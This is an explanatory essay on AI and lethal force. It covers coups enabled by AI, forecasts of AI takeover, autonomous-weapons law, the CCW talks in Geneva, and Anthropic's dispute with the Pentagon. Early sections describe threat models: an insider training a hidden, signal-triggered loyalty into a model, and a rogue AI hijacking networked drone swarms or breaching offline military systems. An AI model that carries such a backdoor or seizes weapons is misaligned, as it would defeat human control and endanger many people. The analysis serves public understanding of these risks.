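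In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that would-be dictators have been limited by their need for soldiers and officials to cooperate, and that AI could take over the work of those people. They worry that machines could be built to obey one leader, or that an insider at an AI company might train a hidden loyalty into a model that an army later buys. Such a loyalty would be hard to detect in tests if the model revealed it only in response to a particular signal.

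However, human refusal is an unreliable protection. In Beijing in 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters around Tiananmen Square. His superiors removed him, and the army, including his former troops, killed hundreds of people, perhaps many more. A force of machines would also have trouble governing. Drones can scatter a crowd or kill a rival, but they can't collect taxes or run a railway, and the rest of the army might fight back.

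Of the two dangers, seizure of power by people needs fewer untested assumptions, because people already try to seize power by force and often succeed. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, about half of them successful. But nobody has seen an attempt in which autonomous weapons replaced troops.

### Maintenance, separate networks and small onboard programs

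An AI that killed most of humanity in the near future would soon stop running, because machines depend on people. A short-range drone's battery lasts about an hour, so a fleet of them is harmless within a day unless somebody recharges it. Data centres need electricity, cooling and spare parts, and the factories that make their chips need thousands of specialists.

This is a very good objection to the idea that AI could wipe out humanity next year, but it does less to rule out a smaller catastrophe. Human dictators also depend on workers, and they have kept them working with wages and threats while killing large numbers of other people. The objection will also get weaker as factories and power stations need fewer staff, though that change could take much longer than progress in software.

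Military systems are another obstacle, because armies keep many of them off the internet, use different equipment from one another, and can require an officer to arm a weapon by hand. But offline systems can still be breached. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, reached offline computers at an Iranian uranium plant, probably on a USB stick, and wrecked centrifuges there. Armies also put AI models on their protected networks themselves, as the United States did with Claude in Maven.

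Autonomy can make a weapon harder for a rogue AI to take over. The Russian drone that struck Zaporizhzhia had no antenna, so it was immune to jamming and no rogue AI could have seized it in flight. An attacker would have had to alter its software or its mission before launch, when the people preparing it might have noticed. A networked swarm that takes orders from a central computer would be much easier to hijack all at once.

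The program on a cheap drone matches camera images to a few categories and steers, so it cannot form a plan or decide to disobey or turn on its makers. The danger of losing control therefore lies mainly in the larger systems that plan missions, write code and pass on orders. But the drone's program also cannot refuse an order, so it will attack for whoever sets its target profile.

### Biological weapons

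AI could also contribute to mass deaths by helping people make biological weapons, which, unlike drones, can spread from one victim to the next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reports that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices make such weapons. In September 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known biological or chemical weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Making these weapons also requires materials and laboratory skills that are hard to get, and it is uncertain how much AI reduces those difficulties. Safeguards are weakest for models that anyone can download. One study listed by UK AISI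 found that excluding dangerous data from the training of downloadable biological models works as a safeguard, but that further training may undo the effect.

### How likely experts think a catastrophe is

Christiano's estimates depend on what AI companies do. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that an AI takeover in the next year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly more likely than 10 per cent if developers race ahead without precautions (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He also gave about a one-in-three chance that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost everything, would arrive within a year at the current pace. In Toronto he described a takeover within three years as "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. An even chance over three years is about 21 per cent a year, which is consistent with what he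 told Patel.

He recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation but said he was speaking as a private citizen. According to Constantin, he also admitted that few people share his view that companies should stop improving their training algorithms until they have better security.

Other researchers expect slower progress. Ege Erdil, for example, argued on Patel's podcast in 2025 that full automation of work was probably still decades away. His forecast was about capability rather than deaths, but a later date also affects the risk of deaths because it gives people more time to find and fix faults.

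Researchers asked directly about catastrophe in two older projects. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for superforecasters, who have a record of accurately predicting world events, and specialists in various risks.

| Who | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
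| Christiano, 2026 | AI takeover within a year | About 10% |
| Christiano, 2026 | AI takeover within three years, at full speed | About 50% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment | 5% (median) |
| AI specialists, 2022 | AI kills over a tenth of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 12% (median) |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | The same | 2% (median) |

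The rows describe different events over different periods, so they can't be averaged. Only the two rows from the tournament are answers to the same question, and they differ by a factor of about six. The participants had months to debate each other and were paid for good arguments, yet the two groups' views hardly converged. Both projects came before most of the progress that alarmed Christiano, so the same people might give different answers today.

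### Why these numbers are judgements

A forecaster who gives a 10 per cent chance of an AI takeover is expressing a degree of confidence, based on trends, experiments and an opinion of each premise. This differs from the UN's figure for civilians killed by drones in a month, which is a count, and from an insurer's estimate of the risk of a house fire, which is a frequency calculated by dividing past fires by the number of houses. Nobody can calculate a frequency for AI takeovers, because there have been none and there is only one world to observe.

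Such opinions are sensitive to wording. Grace and colleagues asked a different group of the researchers they surveyed how likely humans' inability to control AI was to cause extinction or disempowerment. The median answer was 10 per cent, double the median for AI causing the same outcome in any way. The narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one, so at least part of the difference must come from how the question was worded or who answered it.

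People who already think AI is dangerous are more likely to spend their careers studying it, which may push specialists' estimates up. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on questions about the next year or two, and they may not be as good at predicting something without precedent.

It will take years to tell which forecasts of an AI takeover are right. Suppose someone considers two forecasts equally likely to be right, one giving a takeover a 10 per cent chance each year and the other 1 per cent. After one year without a takeover, that person should be only 52 per cent confident in the lower forecast. After ten such years the figure would be about 72 per cent, and by then the AI systems in use would have little in common with the ones either forecaster had in mind.

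## Laws, military policies and treaty talks

Apart from the rules on landmines, no treaty deals specifically with weapons that choose their own targets. Armies that use such weapons must still obey the law of war, and some governments have added policies of their own. In November 2026 the 128 members of a UN weapons convention met in Geneva. Most wanted to start negotiating a binding treaty, but the members agreed to draft an "instrument" that may not be binding.

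### Is the existing law enough?

The law of war binds every party to an armed conflict, including rebel groups, and it applies equally to weapons controlled by software. An army that sends an autonomous drone into a crowded market breaks the same rules as one that shells the market. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions also requires states that have joined the protocol to review each new weapon to determine whether using it would be unlawful. The United States has not joined the protocol, but its armed forces carry out similar reviews under their own rules.

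Russia considers the existing rules sufficient. In a 2025 submission to the UN, it wrote that it saw no "convincing reasons" for new restrictions on weapons that use AI. A year earlier, it had argued that principles of humanity and the public conscience could not justify a ban by themselves. The Russian Foreign Ministry opposes "artificial prohibitions" and says the existing rules should be applied fully and in good faith. The Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026) reports that Russian diplomats also defend autonomy on humanitarian grounds, arguing that machines are more precise and do not get tired.

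American diplomats start from a similar position, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). They argue that the law already requires human judgment where it matters most, and that a fixed standard of control would handicap American forces against enemies who ignore it. They also point out that the right amount of human input varies. A system that shoots down drones approaching a ship may need less than an attack drone over a city.

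The ICRC (2026) replies that existing law restricts autonomous weapons but "does not provide all the answers". For example, an attacker must do everything feasible to verify a target, but no rule sets how long a drone may keep searching after someone last checked the area, or what share of wrong selections is acceptable. If software picks the wrong object two times out of three, as in the earlier example of a drone over a town, most lawyers would call the attack indiscriminate. If it is wrong one time in ten, they would probably disagree with each other. The law sets no acceptable error rate for human pilots either, but a pilot decides about one target at a time, while an officer who activates a hundred drones has to accept an error rate in advance.

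How much a new treaty would protect civilians depends on whether they die because the law is vague or because armies ignore it. The drone pilots who hunted cyclists in Kherson broke rules that nobody disputes, so a new treaty would probably not have stopped them. More precise rules would help most with armies that try to obey the law but disagree about how it applies to autonomous weapons.

Treaty prohibitions would also make violations easier to prove. To show that an attack was disproportionate, an investigator has to establish what the commander expected to gain and how many civilians they expected to harm. If a treaty prohibited autonomous attacks on people, the investigator would only need to know what the weapon was and what it was programmed to target.

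### Who answers for an unlawful killing

Governments agree that a machine cannot be held responsible. The United States says responsibility stays with commanders, operators and those who design or approve the weapon. Russia assigns it to the commander or official who sets and orders the mission. But a person who is responsible in principle may still avoid conviction, because criminal courts mostly punish people for what they intended or knew.

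Suppose an autonomous drone kills a family in their car. If a commander set it to attack civilian cars, the software is no defence, and the commander can be tried for murder. If the commander only knew that the software sometimes mistook family cars for military ones, a prosecution is much harder, because awareness of a risk may not amount to the intent and knowledge that the International Criminal Court generally requires. If the software had passed honestly conducted tests and failed in a way nobody foresaw, it may be that nobody committed a crime, as when a fin breaks off an ordinary missile. In each case, the state must still pay compensation if the attack violated the law of war.

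Autonomy probably widens the "accountability gap" that critics describe, though the gap is not entirely new. Different people train the model, accept the test results, draw the search area and launch the drone, and each can blame the others. A drone without a data link may leave no recording to settle who was responsible.

The draft text that states discussed in Geneva included a traceability requirement, according to the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). An army could meet it by storing, for each launch, the software version, the target profile, the confidence threshold and the name of the officer who approved them. Such records save lives only if commanders expect somebody to read them, and the Pentagon's long delay in publishing its investigation of the Minab school strike gives commanders little reason to expect that.

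### What four governments require of their own forces

**United States.** Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and updated in 2023, allows autonomous weapons but requires realistic testing and a legal review. Designers must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment". A weapon that cannot finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended must stop or ask an operator for further instructions. Senior officials must review and approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Supervised systems that defend a base or ship against incoming weapons are exempt from this review if they do not target people, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive it in urgent cases.

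The directive could save lives by catching faults before a weapon reaches the field, but only if someone has to act on the test results. The Army's tests revealed Patriot's tendency to misclassify aircraft years before it shot down two of them. The directive also binds only American forces, and the department can rewrite it without Congress's approval. President Trump ordered such a rewrite in June 2026.

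The Lieber Institute doubts that a standard this flexible would hold up in a long war. It cites Gaza, where officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each name that Lavender produced. The word "appropriate" does not rule out a review that short. The institute recommends a minimum review procedure and stricter control for the riskiest functions.

Ukraine's ban on letting AI carry out the final stage of an attack on people reportedly helped end the "Terminator mode" project after the test near Bakhmut. If so, this is a rare case of a rule, in this case a national one, keeping an autonomous weapon out of regular use. The ban may not last now that Russia uses autonomous drones.

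Russia's 2022 policy document on military AI makes people accountable for the use of force, but Russia considers the "forms and methods" of human control its own decision. It lists several possible controls, including limits on target types, areas and times, and a technical means of stopping the weapon. The list is close to what the ICRC wants, except that Russia treats the measures as optional. The drone that struck Zaporizhzhia reportedly had no antenna, so nobody could stop it after takeoff.

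**China.** In a 2022 working paper for the UN talks, China proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulating the rest, but it defined "unacceptable" so narrowly that the ban would cover very few weapons. A weapon must be lethal, operate without any human intervention throughout its task, be impossible to stop, kill indiscriminately, and learn on its own in ways that go beyond human expectations. The Zaporizhzhia drone probably would not meet all five conditions, because nothing suggests that its software kept learning after launch. Like Russia, China prefers to keep the discussion in the UN forum where decisions require consensus.

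### How the Geneva conference ended

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty to which they can attach protocols on particular weapons. In March 2026 Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador chairing the expert talks, told Reuters (2026) that if states kept waiting, they would "be overtaken by technological developments".

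Talks made some progress in September. *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (Geo News, 2026) reports that nearly 130 countries agreed on a text that defines these weapons. On 29 October, a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to call on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding, but the vote showed how few governments openly oppose negotiations.

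The CCW's review conference opened on 16 November. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked the delegates for a binding treaty with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", according to *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026). Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other countries led the push for such a treaty. Jurist reports that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding treaty or were open to negotiating one. Peru's ambassador had proposed 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years, with a draft protocol by 2028.

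However, the CCW's consensus rule lets a single member block a decision. Russia held up the agenda on the first day. Løvold (2026) had reported in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* that diplomats expected Russia to object to letting observers such as the European Union speak.

The text then grew weaker through the week. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how it changed:

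1. Early in the week, a clear majority backed negotiating a legally binding protocol.
2. On Friday, the proposal became a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law. Nobody seemed sure what a framework protocol was.
3. At about two on Saturday morning, states were considering whether to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
4. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

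Under the final mandate, states are to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. They will decide whether it will be binding only after drafting it. The presiding Swiss ambassador called the result a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of discussion. Løvold, however, concludes that states serious about a treaty will have to pursue it elsewhere.

American opposition has hardened. In 2023 the State Department told Breaking Defense that negotiating a treaty while states disagreed so fundamentally was "likely to fail". It wanted states to clarify existing law first, and said they could then "responsibly develop" a formal treaty. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, US delegates objected in 2025 that "context-appropriate human judgment and control" was a new term that the law did not require, and that states interpreted it and similar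 terms differently. In March 2026 they proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, and by November the United States favoured voluntary norms.

The American delegates are right that states mean different things by human control. But negotiators often settle what such terms mean during treaty talks, and by September they had at least defined the weapons. The worry that enemies would not comply is harder to answer, because it remains even if everyone agrees on the wording.

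An agreement reached in Geneva will not save lives soon. The CCW's most recent protocol, on unexploded munitions, was adopted in 2003 and took three years to enter into force. If the experts produce a binding protocol in late 2028, a similar delay would mean it enters into force in late 2031. Even then, it would bind only the states that had accepted it.

### The ICRC's limits, applied to Zaporizhzhia

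The ICRC wants to ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. It would prohibit those whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit, and all those that target people. The rest would be allowed to target only objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks, missiles and warships. Since 2021, it has also called for limits on where and for how long these weapons operate, and for people to be able to supervise them and switch them off.

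The proposed ban on targeting people covers any weapon whose target profile represents a person, and any weapon "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". The quoted wording closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 mine ban treaty. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon would not seriously endanger civilians or wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also fears that police forces and criminals would get hold of these weapons.

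In July 2026, a drone reportedly looking for propane tanks at a petrol station killed three people. The strike shows what each limit would do.

| Proposed limit | The Zaporizhzhia drone | Would the limit have forbidden the attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Effects that users can anticipate and limit | It failed to get round a building, but Russia's test results are unknown | Possibly |
| No targeting of people | The software was looking for tanks of gas | No |
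| Only objects that are military by nature | A petrol station in a city is not | Yes |
| Limits on place, with a person able to intervene | Civilians were nearby and the drone had no antenna | Yes |

The ICRC's restriction to objects that are military by nature would have protected the three people who died, whereas the ban on targeting people, which gets the most attention from campaigners, would not have. Under existing law, Russia could argue that the petrol station was a military target because it supplied Ukrainian army vehicles, and an investigator would then have to find out who bought fuel there. The ICRC's rule would make that argument irrelevant, because a petrol station that serves an army is still not military by nature.

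Earlier versions of the Geneva text included this rule, but it had been removed by July 2026. The ICRC asked states to restore it but still considered the draft good enough to begin negotiations. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) made a related complaint that an earlier draft's prohibitions largely repeated existing law. A treaty that largely repeated existing law would have added little protection at the petrol station.

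The ICRC's limits would still allow many of the uses that save lives. Israel's Harpy attacks radars, and interceptors shoot down missiles and attack drones, all of which are military by nature. The V2U could attack tanks but not vans, and the drones near Bakhmut, which reportedly attacked everything they detected, would be illegal. But the limits would not protect tank crews, even though an autonomous drone that destroys a tank usually kills or injures people.

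These rules would greatly limit an army fighting infantry. Soldiers in trenches are the most common target at the front in Ukraine. A country whose pilots are dying or whose radio links are jammed would have to go without a weapon its enemy might use. This military disadvantage is probably the main obstacle to the ICRC's proposal, more than any doubt about definitions.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

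A company that supplies AI can also limit its use through contracts. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the most capable AI models were not yet reliable enough to select and attack targets without human involvement. He accepted that such weapons might one day be essential to national defence, and did not object to them in principle.

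The Pentagon replied that it needed the models for "any lawful use" and that the law and its own policies already set the limits. It then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which shut the company out of defence work. OpenAI reached an agreement that referred to the Pentagon's existing requirements for human control, according to the Lieber Institute. Both companies were concerned about human control, but OpenAI's agreement relied on policies that the Pentagon can change.

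The reliability argument is plausible for a language model that chooses targets. It is consistent with Anthropic's later tests, in which one model's software mistook a wall for a doorway and flew a drone into it. But the argument has little bearing on the small recognition models in cheap drones, which armies can get without Anthropic. The Pentagon also reasonably objects to letting a company decide how an elected government fights. A commander who depends on a model needs to know that its maker won't restrict it during a war.

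On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation 2–1. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In August, a court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case, The Next Web reported. The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

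Anthropic's refusal has probably not prevented any deaths so far, because other companies took over the work. If all the leading suppliers had insisted on the same terms, the Pentagon would have had to accept them or use weaker models. The ruling makes it less likely that suppliers will do this, because they now know they could lose their place in the defence market if they make a similar demand.

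### An American and Chinese understanding without a text

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed military AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America (2026), no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, and that China, in its account, called for AI to remain "always under human control".

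Without a text, the meaning of "involved" is unclear. It could mean that a person approves every strike, or only that a person chooses the area and the type of target before launch, as the people who sent the drone to Zaporizhzhia did. The two countries were more precise in November 2024, when both governments' published accounts of a meeting between Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That statement was not binding either, but each government could cite the other's published account.

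A shared understanding could still reduce the risk of accidental war. If American and Chinese officers both expect a person to be responsible for an uncrewed ship that comes too close, they have a reason to call the other side before firing. They would need to know whom to call and what each side had promised, preferably in writing.

### What the bans on mines and cluster munitions achieved

If talks in the CCW stay blocked, willing states could negotiate a treaty elsewhere. States did this for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and for cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area, in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty.

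The mine ban still had a large effect. About 160 states belong to it, and its members have destroyed tens of millions of stored mines. The *Landmine Monitor*, an annual count that campaigners publish, recorded about 25 people killed or injured each day in 1999 and about nine in 2013. Casualties also fell because several wars ended in those years and clearance teams removed many old mines. They have since risen again, reaching more than 6,000 in 2024, largely because of new wars and homemade mines.

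The treaty has been weakest where governments fear an invasion. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left it between December 2025 and February 2026. They border Russia, which never joined and has laid mines across Ukraine. Ukraine also announced that it was leaving, but the treaty does not allow a country at war to complete its withdrawal until the fighting ends. Ukraine has since declared its obligations suspended.

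The record on cluster munitions is similar. Reportedly, no country has used them while a member of the convention that bans them. But Russia and Ukraine, which are not members, have used them against each other, and the United States has supplied them to Ukraine. In March 2025, Lithuania became the first member to withdraw. The remaining members still meet, most recently in Laos, which is still clearing American bombs from the 1960s and 1970s (Fruet, 2026, *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament*).

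These cases give some support to the American argument about enemies who do not comply. A country may give up a useful weapon in peacetime, then want it back when an attack from a country outside the treaty seems more likely. Autonomous drones are probably more useful than mines to an army short of soldiers, so a ban on them would be harder to maintain. States banned blinding laser weapons much more easily, through the CCW in 1995, before any army depended on them. It is too late to ban drones that attack vehicles before armies depend on them, but it may not be too late for drones that hunt people, which fewer armies have used and Ukraine officially forbids.

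A treaty also binds only its members, so even perfect compliance can prevent only the deaths they would have caused. Russia's drone caused the only confirmed deaths, so a treaty that Russia refused to join would not have prevented them. Such a treaty might still discourage banks from financing the weapons and companies from exporting them, but that matters more for armed groups and small armies, which buy much of their equipment abroad, than for Russia.

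### Checking what the software does

Autonomy is far harder to inspect than mines, which inspectors can count in a warehouse and watch soldiers blow up. The same drone can be remotely operated or autonomous, depending on its software. Even if inspectors check every drone and find that the software requires a pilot's approval to attack, a technician can load a different version as soon as they leave. Governments are also unlikely to show their targeting code to inspectors from rival states, who could use it to design better decoys.

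Some evidence is harder to change. A drone with no antenna or cable cannot receive a pilot's approval, so if it also carries a camera and a recognition model, there is reason to suspect that it selects its own targets. A treaty could require a communication link on any drone able to select targets. It could also require a tamper-resistant log of who approved each strike, which investigators could examine after a suspicious death. Neither measure would stop a government determined to cheat, and an army at war might refuse to hand over its logs.

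The mine ban worked without routine inspections. Member countries report on their own stockpiles, while journalists, doctors and campaigners look for evidence of new use. Outsiders could check some limits on autonomous weapons in a similar way. If enough of a drone survives for someone to read its software, they can usually tell whether it was sent to attack a tank or a petrol station, though they may never learn how carefully an officer thought before activating it.
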